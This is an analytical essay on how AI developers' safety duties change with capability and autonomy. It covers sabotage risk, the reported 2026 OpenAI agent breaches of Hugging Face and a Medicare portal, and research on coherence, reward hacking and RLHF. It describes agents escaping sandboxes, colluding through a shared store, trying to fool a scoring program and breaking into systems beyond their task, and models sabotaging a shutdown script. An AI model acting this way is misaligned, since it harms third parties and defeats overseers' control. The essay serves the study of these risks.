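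This finding matters because a safety argument that relies on a model's lack of skill stops holding as models improve. Suppose sabotage succeeds only if the model is skilled enough and Alder's safeguards fail. The current model is skilled enough in 1% of attempts, and the safeguards fail in half of those, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. If a later model is skilled enough in 80% of attempts, 40% succeed with the same safeguards. To get back to 0.5%, Alder would need safeguards that fail only once in 160 times, against a model that is probably better at getting around them.

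Alder could instead make attempts 80 times rarer. It would then need tests good enough to confirm the reduction, and METR doubted that Anthropic had such tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also appeals to limited ability, with its first claim being that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. If they can, a developer that waits to replace the argument from weakness until its models can evade its safeguards may learn that they can too late. The developer would therefore have a duty to replace the argument while it still holds.

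### When more capable means safer

There is a good case that capability often reduces risk. A model that understands what people want is less likely to wreck a project by mistake. Opus 4.8, for example, took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic found it much less likely than any earlier model to stay silent about flawed code. Thezvi's *Claude Mythos* similarly reports that, in everyday use, Mythos Preview made the overeager mistakes of earlier models, but less often.

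Capability alone does not explain why Mythos Preview was better aligned. After the early incidents, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised the model for actions such as giving itself extra permissions or doing far more than the user had asked. The final version behaved better than the early ones, which were already very capable. Greater understanding may have helped the model learn from these exercises, but Anthropic still had to notice the problem and write them.

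Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions. The effect on deception and power-seeking was limited, so the improvement doesn't seem to be faked, but the tests probably overstate it a little.

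More capable models can also help with defence. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to look for security holes in its sandboxes, and another Claude model checks proposed changes to the company's code. This works only if the models check honestly. A model that deliberately overlooked certain holes would be worse than no check, because people would trust the result.

The safety argument is strongest when a more capable model takes over a job that a weaker one was already doing, with the same permissions and supervision. Clients on the same easy path are better off with the experienced guide. If Alder replaces its first model with its second on those terms, it could reasonably claim that it has made its customers safer and owes no extra precautions for that use. It could not claim this for new jobs that nobody would have trusted to the first model, and those jobs are a large part of why customers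 pay for a better model.

The argument also implies that withholding a more capable model can do more harm. While Alder keeps a flaw-finding model from a hospital's engineers, the flaws stay in the hospital's software, where attackers could find them. Before withholding the model, Alder has to weigh the break-ins that could result against the ones a release would make possible, and the answer may be different for a release to the hospital than for one to the general public.

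## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026: autonomy and who must answer for it

In two incidents in June and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. It is hard to tell whether autonomy adds anything to a developer's duty, because capability and autonomy tend to rise together. These incidents help because nobody was approving the agents' steps.

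### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in its products. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

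Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents with no honest way to succeed looked for ways to cheat, and in the process discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. OpenAI also found that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already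 public.

The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program. OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for the answers. The attack was unnecessary in either case, because within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. However, they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

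Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also misused systems belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped training and running the research model. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

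OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same hacking test, but they advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

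### The Medicare portal

The second incident to come to light had happened before the first, on 19 June, Australian time. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

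Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it was sent.

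The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

The Medicare breach did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is more worrying in one respect, because the agent had an ordinary research job of the kind a journalist or an insurance company might give it. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, so it is not surprising that they hacked.

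### Amodei's inference

Amodei (2026), who heads OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he argues that a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a group could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This was one of his two main reasons for proposing that the industry slow down. He also says that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

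This inference assumes that the misalignment would persist as agents became more capable. OpenAI's records give some support for that, because the training that made the research model better at its tasks also made it behave worse. When the company reviewed that training, it found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had increased as training went on. Some agents had broken the rules to get a right answer, and the training process had rewarded them for it.

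But a developer that discovers such rewards can remove them, and extra training made Mythos Preview less reckless. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Even that reduction may not be enough for a popular product. If agents attempted a break-in once in 100 sessions during testing and once in 10,000 in ordinary use, a million ordinary sessions would still include 100 attempts.

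OpenAI describes the attack as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The Medicare breach makes this explanation less reassuring, because that agent had a research task and turned to the portal after failing to get data elsewhere. People also often make impossible requests outside laboratories, such as asking for files a colleague has deleted or figures nobody has published.

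Amodei's inference also assumes that defences would not keep up. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that models with strong hacking skills can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. The attacking agents ran without OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, but Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it. However, its engineers had trouble getting help from the best models. When they tried to use OpenAI's tools to understand the break-in, the safeguards blocked them, so they turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Defense One (2026).

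A further assumption concerns what the agents wanted. They were trying to pass a test. A more capable group might have realised that the scoring program made no check, and it might then have submitted its answers on the first evening and left Hugging Face alone. Agents would do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage only if the damage served their aim, or if they at least had no reluctance to cause it along the way. These agents showed little reluctance to break into a company's servers. The scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed did not include whether the agents would have done something much worse.

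Amodei can reply that control of many computers helps with almost any aim, including passing tests. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, reached a similar view, writing that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory". The inference is sound as a warning, because OpenAI's controls did little to limit the damage. The incidents provide much less support for Amodei's timing, which he presents only as a worry.

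### The same model with fewer checks

Amodei compares the agents with more capable ones that behave the same way. To isolate the effect of autonomy, we can instead keep capability the same and remove the checks on the agents.

Alder has an agent, and one in every 10,000 steps it takes is seriously harmful. It does 1,000 jobs of 200 steps each, so it attempts 20 harmful steps. If a person must approve every step and catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, two get through. Without this approval requirement, all 20 get through, so the agent does ten times as much harm even though the model is no more capable.

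Alder could add an automatic monitor that also catches nine in ten, which would bring the number back to two. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that an agent can become more autonomous only if people direct or oversee it less often or less closely. Autonomy therefore adds to a developer's duty, because it removes a safeguard that someone has to replace. A higher score on a capability test, by contrast, may or may not mean that a model is more dangerous in practice.

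Speed makes the loss of these checks more serious. Within three hours of the first message on their main board, 53 of OpenAI's agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. The attack on Hugging Face ended six days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. People who read the records a week later are too late to prevent a break-in, though they can still learn from it.

Autonomous agents can also cause harm that no user intended. When a fraudster misuses a chatbot, the developer can close the account and the police can make an arrest. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no malicious user to stop or deter. The precautions had to be in the system or in how OpenAI ran it.

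More than a year before the attack, four researchers at Hugging Face made a similar argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes five levels of agent, from a program whose model only produces text to one whose model writes and runs new code, with people handing over more control at each level. The researchers collected claims about what agents are good and bad for, sorted them under values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how each changed with autonomy. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy, and they saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

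In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The false alarm shows the value of a human check where one mistake could be fatal, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a person should approve every step of a spreadsheet task.

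Mitchell and colleagues analysed arguments and products but did not measure accident rates, so their paper doesn't show how fast the risk rises. Their proposed ban on systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints" is also hard to apply. Many programming agents write and run code within limits their developers have set, and would seem to be allowed. OpenAI's agents also had limits but got past them, so a developer could end up with a prohibited system without intending to build one.

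### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a decision its developer makes, not an automatic result of progress. A developer can build the same model, with the same tools, into products at any of five levels of autonomy.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
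| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Has full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | Can pause the agent or request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or about to do something important | Can approve or refuse |
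| 5 | Observer | Reads a log of what the agent has done | Can only switch it off |

If they are right, a developer that sells a level 5 agent has chosen to omit the checks of level 2 and has to justify that choice. It may have a good reason, since Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy may make sense when the material is so complex that a person's interventions would introduce mistakes.

They also propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and setting. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate. To measure autonomy, testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add human help until it reached a given pass rate. Most existing tests of autonomy rely on measures of capability instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks.

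The Hugging Face attack exposes a weakness in treating autonomy and capability as separate choices. Feng and colleagues allow that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, such as a sandbox, where an agent's actions can't affect the outside world. OpenAI did roughly this, letting its agents work for days because they were supposed to be sealed off, but the agents were capable enough to get out. A developer can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, but a more capable agent needs stronger confinement to be safe at the same level of autonomy.

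### Developer, deployer and user

Responsibility for the OpenAI incidents is easy to assign because OpenAI built the agents, gave them access to its systems and set their tasks. Fortune (2026) suggests that liability for rogue agents like these would probably rest with the company that created them, depending on its prompts and internal controls. In ordinary use, building an agent, giving it access to systems and setting its tasks usually fall to different people.

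Suppose Alder sells its agent to Cedar, an insurance company, and Cedar connects the agent to the internet and to Cedar's customer records. Dana, who works at Cedar, asks the agent what hospitals charge for hip replacements. The agent finds no public price list for one hospital and breaks into that hospital's private files.

How much Dana should answer for depends on how much control she had. An operator would have chosen which sites to visit and had to tell the agent to continue, but as an observer, she would have had a log and an off-switch, and the break-in might have been over before she read the log. She asked a reasonable question and had no real opportunity to prevent the harm.

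That leaves Alder, the developer, and Cedar, its customer. Alder trained the agent, knows how it behaved in tests, decided which levels of autonomy to offer and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Cedar decided to use the agent for this work, what it could reach and whether anyone had to approve its actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations rate how much an agent can do by itself separately from how much they allow it to do. Cedar could, for example, have let a very capable agent read only public web pages. If Cedar gave the agent wider access because that was quicker to set up, it should answer for that decision, but its carelessness would not excuse Alder for selling an agent with a known tendency to break into things.

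Dana would owe more if she had told the agent to get the prices by any means, ignored a warning or turned off an approval requirement. Developers and deployers might be tempted to shift responsibility to users by asking them to approve everything. Feng and colleagues warn that approval can become "meaningless rubber stamping". If Dana receives 300 approval requests a day, her approval of one is poor evidence that she controlled what the agent did next.

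When users have less control over an agent, they also know less about what it does. Nobody was watching the Medicare agent, so the Australian government depended on OpenAI to search its own records and report what it found. A developer of autonomous agents therefore owes the people its agents may have harmed a prompt search of its records and a prompt warning. OpenAI searched thoroughly, but it took at least 29 more days to send the warning, which went to an inbox for tips from the public.

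### What developers can foresee

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose agent. Alder may not know that Cedar has given the agent access to customer records, let alone that Dana will ask about hip replacements. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents able to write new code can create breaches "unforeseen by developers". They take this as a reason not to build such agents, but a developer in court might offer it as an excuse.

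Not having expected an incident is a better excuse the first time than it is later. On 8 May, an agent in training couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to break through the shared software store to reach the internet. OpenAI could plausibly say that it hadn't expected this. By the time OpenAI restarted the hacking test on 7 July, agents had passed messages through the store, taken control of it and crashed it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the significance of the messages. But other staff had seen them, and a company isn't excused by its own failure to pass on what its staff know.

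OpenAI also needed to foresee only that agents given impossible tasks might break out and attack someone, not that the victim would be Hugging Face. Similarly, Alder can foresee that some customers will ask for information that isn't public, even if it knows nothing about Dana. It can test how the agent responds, limit what the agent may do by default, and tell customers like Cedar what the tests found.

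There will still be some uses that only the deployer could have anticipated. If Cedar removes Alder's limits and connects the agent to a hospital's drug pumps without telling Alder, Cedar should bear most of the responsibility. Making developers answer for everything would give deployers less reason to be careful, and might lead developers to refuse customers, such as hospitals, that could benefit a great deal. Strict liability could still make Alder pay for some harm it could not have foreseen.

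## Experiments on whether abler models pursue goals more coherently

The right precautions for an AI system depend on how it tends to go wrong, as well as on how much damage it can do. Suppose Alder sells an agent that orders drugs for a hospital. In training, Alder accidentally rewarded the agent for saving money, so it picks a cheaper, less effective drug whenever it can. A second copy would not be a useful check on the first, because it would approve the same drugs. Now suppose the agent has no such aim, but orders a wrong drug once in every thousand orders, and a different one each time. A second copy would catch most of these mistakes, and Alder would gain little by looking for a hidden aim.

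Many arguments about catastrophic AI assume that more capable systems pursue goals more coherently, so that a very capable system with a wrong aim would pursue it relentlessly. Researchers have started to test this assumption, but their results conflict, partly because they measure different things.

### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher then at Google, challenged the assumption in an essay proposing the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans.

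To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein had volunteers with a background in neuroscience or machine learning list 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five volunteers ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. The second group generally gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent. But the second group's members disagreed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein conceded that clever agents may only seem less coherent because people find their plans harder to recognise.

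He also conceded that a less coherent agent can be more effective. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 and a share of 90% has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 and a share of 50% has an effectiveness of 50. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, similarly argues that a system's influence on its environment matters more than its coherence. If so, a fall in coherence would not by itself reduce what a developer owes.

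### Choices that fit a single ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that coherence rises with capability. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The model had to choose the outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured one letter.

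They then looked for a single ranking that would explain all of a model's choices. They gave each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the model seems to value it, and a variance, which allows for wavering. The chance that the model picks A over B is then:

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) ÷ √(σA² + σB²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If a kayak has an average utility of 2, a horse has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time. A good fit is evidence of coherence, because no set of utilities can fit a model that usually picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over a parrot and the parrot over the kayak.

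The fit improved steadily as models got larger. The chance of finding a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, compared with about 37% for a much smaller Llama model, but even they quite often failed to choose what they supposedly valued most.

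Some of the values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which their values changed, which could make it harder for developers to correct them later. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that current models actively resist correction.

### Neutral answers and untempting prizes

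The rankings barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors or put them in the middle of long software logs. But all these versions forced the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

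They also found, in five leading models, that reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

The neutral answers greatly weaken the claim that GPT-4o values Japanese lives more than American ones. They weaken the claim about coherence less, since a model that always answers "no preference" is perfectly consistent. Khan and colleagues also retested only one model on one kind of comparison, and they averaged its ratings instead of fitting utilities.

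Mazeika and colleagues also considered indifference. They found that a model with no clear preference often picked "A" every time or "B" every time, and that swapping the options and averaging the results produced an even split. However, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a model might also break ties by some weak association with a country's name. Swapping the options would not reveal this kind of tie-breaking.

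A harder test is to improve one of the options. A model that picks A over B should also pick a better version of A over B, but according to Graham and colleagues, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that models at every level of capability often don't. They also cite *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task.

Preferences matter for a developer's duties mainly if they affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, so by this measure the models were very coherent. Each model then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund something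 the model had ranked either high or low.

Offering models a prize they had ranked highly in forced choices did not detectably improve their work. Other language models, judging without knowing which prize was on offer, preferred the work done for the high-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, about as often as chance. When the researchers told the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models could have done better. Models do sometimes respond to what is at stake, since their work got worse when the prize was tied to a plainly harmful cause.

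The experiment used only single pieces of writing, and an agent that works for days might behave differently. Still, it shows that consistent stated preferences don't establish that a model has aims it will work for. A developer that finds a disturbing preference ranking has reason to test whether the model acts on it before concluding that the model has a dangerous goal.

### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026) instead studied how models fail. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and checked whether it made the same mistake each time or different ones.

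They split a model's error into two parts. Bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice here, is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error = bias² + variance

Incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg, and Alder asks each of its two models for the dose four times.

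| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (mg) | 110, 130, 110, 130 | 95, 115, 95, 115 |
| Average answer | 120 | 105 |
| Bias² | 20² = 400 | 5² = 25 |
| Variance | 10² = 100 | 10² = 100 |
| Error | 500 | 125 |
| Incoherence | 20% | 80% |

The second model has a quarter of the first model's error but four times its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. Its answers vary exactly as much as the first model's, so its incoherence is higher only because its bias is lower.

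Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples for each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. For multiple-choice answers, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

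Their clearest result was that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Models reason for longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

Long reasoning may still not be the cause of the incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 became slightly less incoherent.

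The results on size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models answered more questions correctly at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more coherent with size. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed equally incoherent or became less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the general-knowledge test.

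The researchers also trained their own small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models ended up closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the systems weren't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown.

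### Disputes over the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this definition bears little relation to what people usually mean by incoherence. A model that rarely errs can score as very incoherent if its few errors are scattered, as Alder's second model partly illustrates. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that most of the experiments on size instead show larger models making more coherent errors. On the general-knowledge test, for example, Gemma 3's errors became more coherent with size in four of the five groups of questions.

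In replies to the post, members of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. But they defended their main point, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce a model's total error but not to change the shares that come from bias and variance, so a very powerful model's failures could still be erratic.

The post also objects that the paper ignores models that hide a bad aim. The team replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is right if the model acts on its aim during the test. But a model that behaved well until it had a good opportunity to pursue its aim would make no extra errors in the test, and the formula can only divide errors that testers have seen.

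Graham and colleagues doubt that variance is a good measure of incoherence, because a coherent model may also vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference among the answers. In one experiment, models often sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they finished a set of problems. The sabotage, which had looked like self-preservation, largely stopped when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems.

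They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a sensible agent should have a settled view, and asked each model every question 20 times. A language model sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if no single agent could sincerely hold both. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect consistency. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to the one Hägele and colleagues described.

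This is good evidence that current models rarely contradict themselves on simple questions. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove the models are coherent in general, because they designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions. It also does little to weaken the result about length, since the questions were short and the models were not working as agents.

The models that did badly were ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was in 20 attempts. Another, trained on facts that matched Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?"

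Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, much as medical researchers use mice. If Alder's monitoring catches one of these models, Alder has learned little about whether the monitoring would catch a model that steadily pursued a bad aim. Mixing harmless examples into the training data restored consistency in a few trials with politically slanted models, so better stand-ins may be possible.

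### A different kind of duty

Alder's two models show why a developer's response should depend on how its system fails. If Alder averages four independent answers, the variance falls from 100 to 25 and the bias stays the same. This cuts the second model's error from 125 to 50, but the first model's only from 500 to 425, because most of that error comes from a mistake the model makes every time. To fix that mistake, Alder has to find out why the model's doses are too high.

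If more capable models pursue goals more coherently, their developers should put more of their effort into finding out what those goals are. They would need to examine what their training rewards and test how a model behaves when it seems to have a chance to do harm unnoticed. They could not rely on copies of the model to check one another, since many copies might act on the same goal, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer that could not determine a very capable system's goals would have a strong reason not to release it.

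If capable systems mostly fail erratically, their developers owe the kind of care that engineers take with dangerous machinery. Alder should break long jobs into shorter ones, add an independent check at each stage, and keep backups. Averaging over repeated attempts doesn't help with many of an agent's actions, such as deleting a database, because the first attempt already does the damage. So Alder should make as many actions as possible reversible and require approval for the rest.

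Testing would have to change as well. A single well-designed test may reveal a consistent bad aim, but testers will find a random failure only if they run the system enough times. If Alder runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Sohl-Dickstein finds incoherence somewhat reassuring because it would be obvious throughout development and so less likely to surprise anyone. But a failure that happens once in a million uses might not be obvious during development.

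A rule that only requires more safety effort as capability rises can fail to account for this difference. Alder could double its spending on the hospital agent, spend it all on running extra copies as reviewers, and still never catch the cost-cutting. Alder owes more care as the expected harm grows, even if coherence doesn't, and it should choose the kind of care according to whether the harm would come from a consistent aim or from scattered mistakes.

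Even if most failures turn out to be erratic, developers would still have to worry about what their models aim for. Hägele and colleagues think their results make it relatively more important to study badly chosen training goals and reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing what its developer wanted. As a model gets better at pursuing what its training rewards, its bias and variance relative to that target may both shrink, but any mistake in the target itself remains. The hospital agent's cost-cutting would be a failure of this kind. Alder itself would have put the bad aim into the training, so it could look for it in its own records before searching the model.

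The answer may also differ between products built on the same model. Current models are consistent on short, simple questions, but in tests by Hägele and colleagues, models' errors became more scattered as tasks got longer. Alder's main duty might therefore be to search for shared mistakes in a chatbot that answers quick questions, but to provide backups and checkpoints for an agent that works all week. As a simple first check, Alder can rerun a failed test another 30 times to see whether the agent does the same thing again.

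## Safety research that also makes models more capable

Suppose Alder finds the reward that taught its hospital agent to buy cheaper drugs, and develops a training method that makes the agent safer by getting it to order what doctors want. If the same method makes Alder's other models better at programming and translation, Alder has also produced a capability spillover, a gain in general capability from work meant to improve safety. Spillovers complicate the idea that developers of more capable systems owe more safety, because a developer that does safety work may end up owing more of it.

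### Learning from human feedback

The standard example of a spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue a text, so someone who asks it for a recipe may get a list of similar requests. To make it more helpful, researchers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score (r) that predicts these choices, usually with this formula:

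P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The researchers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Nobody has to define a good answer, which helps with qualities such as politeness that are easier to recognise than to describe.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he saw it as a first step in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the aims people intend. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people often can't judge the consequences of what a model does, and because a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted a working version so that he could study these problems and build better methods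 on top of it.

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Two months later, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users and said they could not recall a consumer app that had grown faster.

### Did it speed up the race?

Christiano still defended the work on RLHF after ChatGPT's success. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems before they have basic solutions, and that few people will listen to a warning about how RLHF might fail if nobody has built it. He thought other people would have developed it anyway once it became valuable. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

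Christiano's third argument was that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later, when people noticed. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have models close to the dangerous level, so he would rather models approach that level gradually.

In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because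 the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would suggest that imitation was a poor substitute. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly. Neither knew for certain how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so its behavior is only weak evidence about whether imitation can replace RLHF.

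Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic counted $10 billion out of the $200 billion to $500 billion invested in AI in 2023, an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and worried even more about how many companies had joined the race. Both guesses are about the whole release, and RLHF was only part of it.

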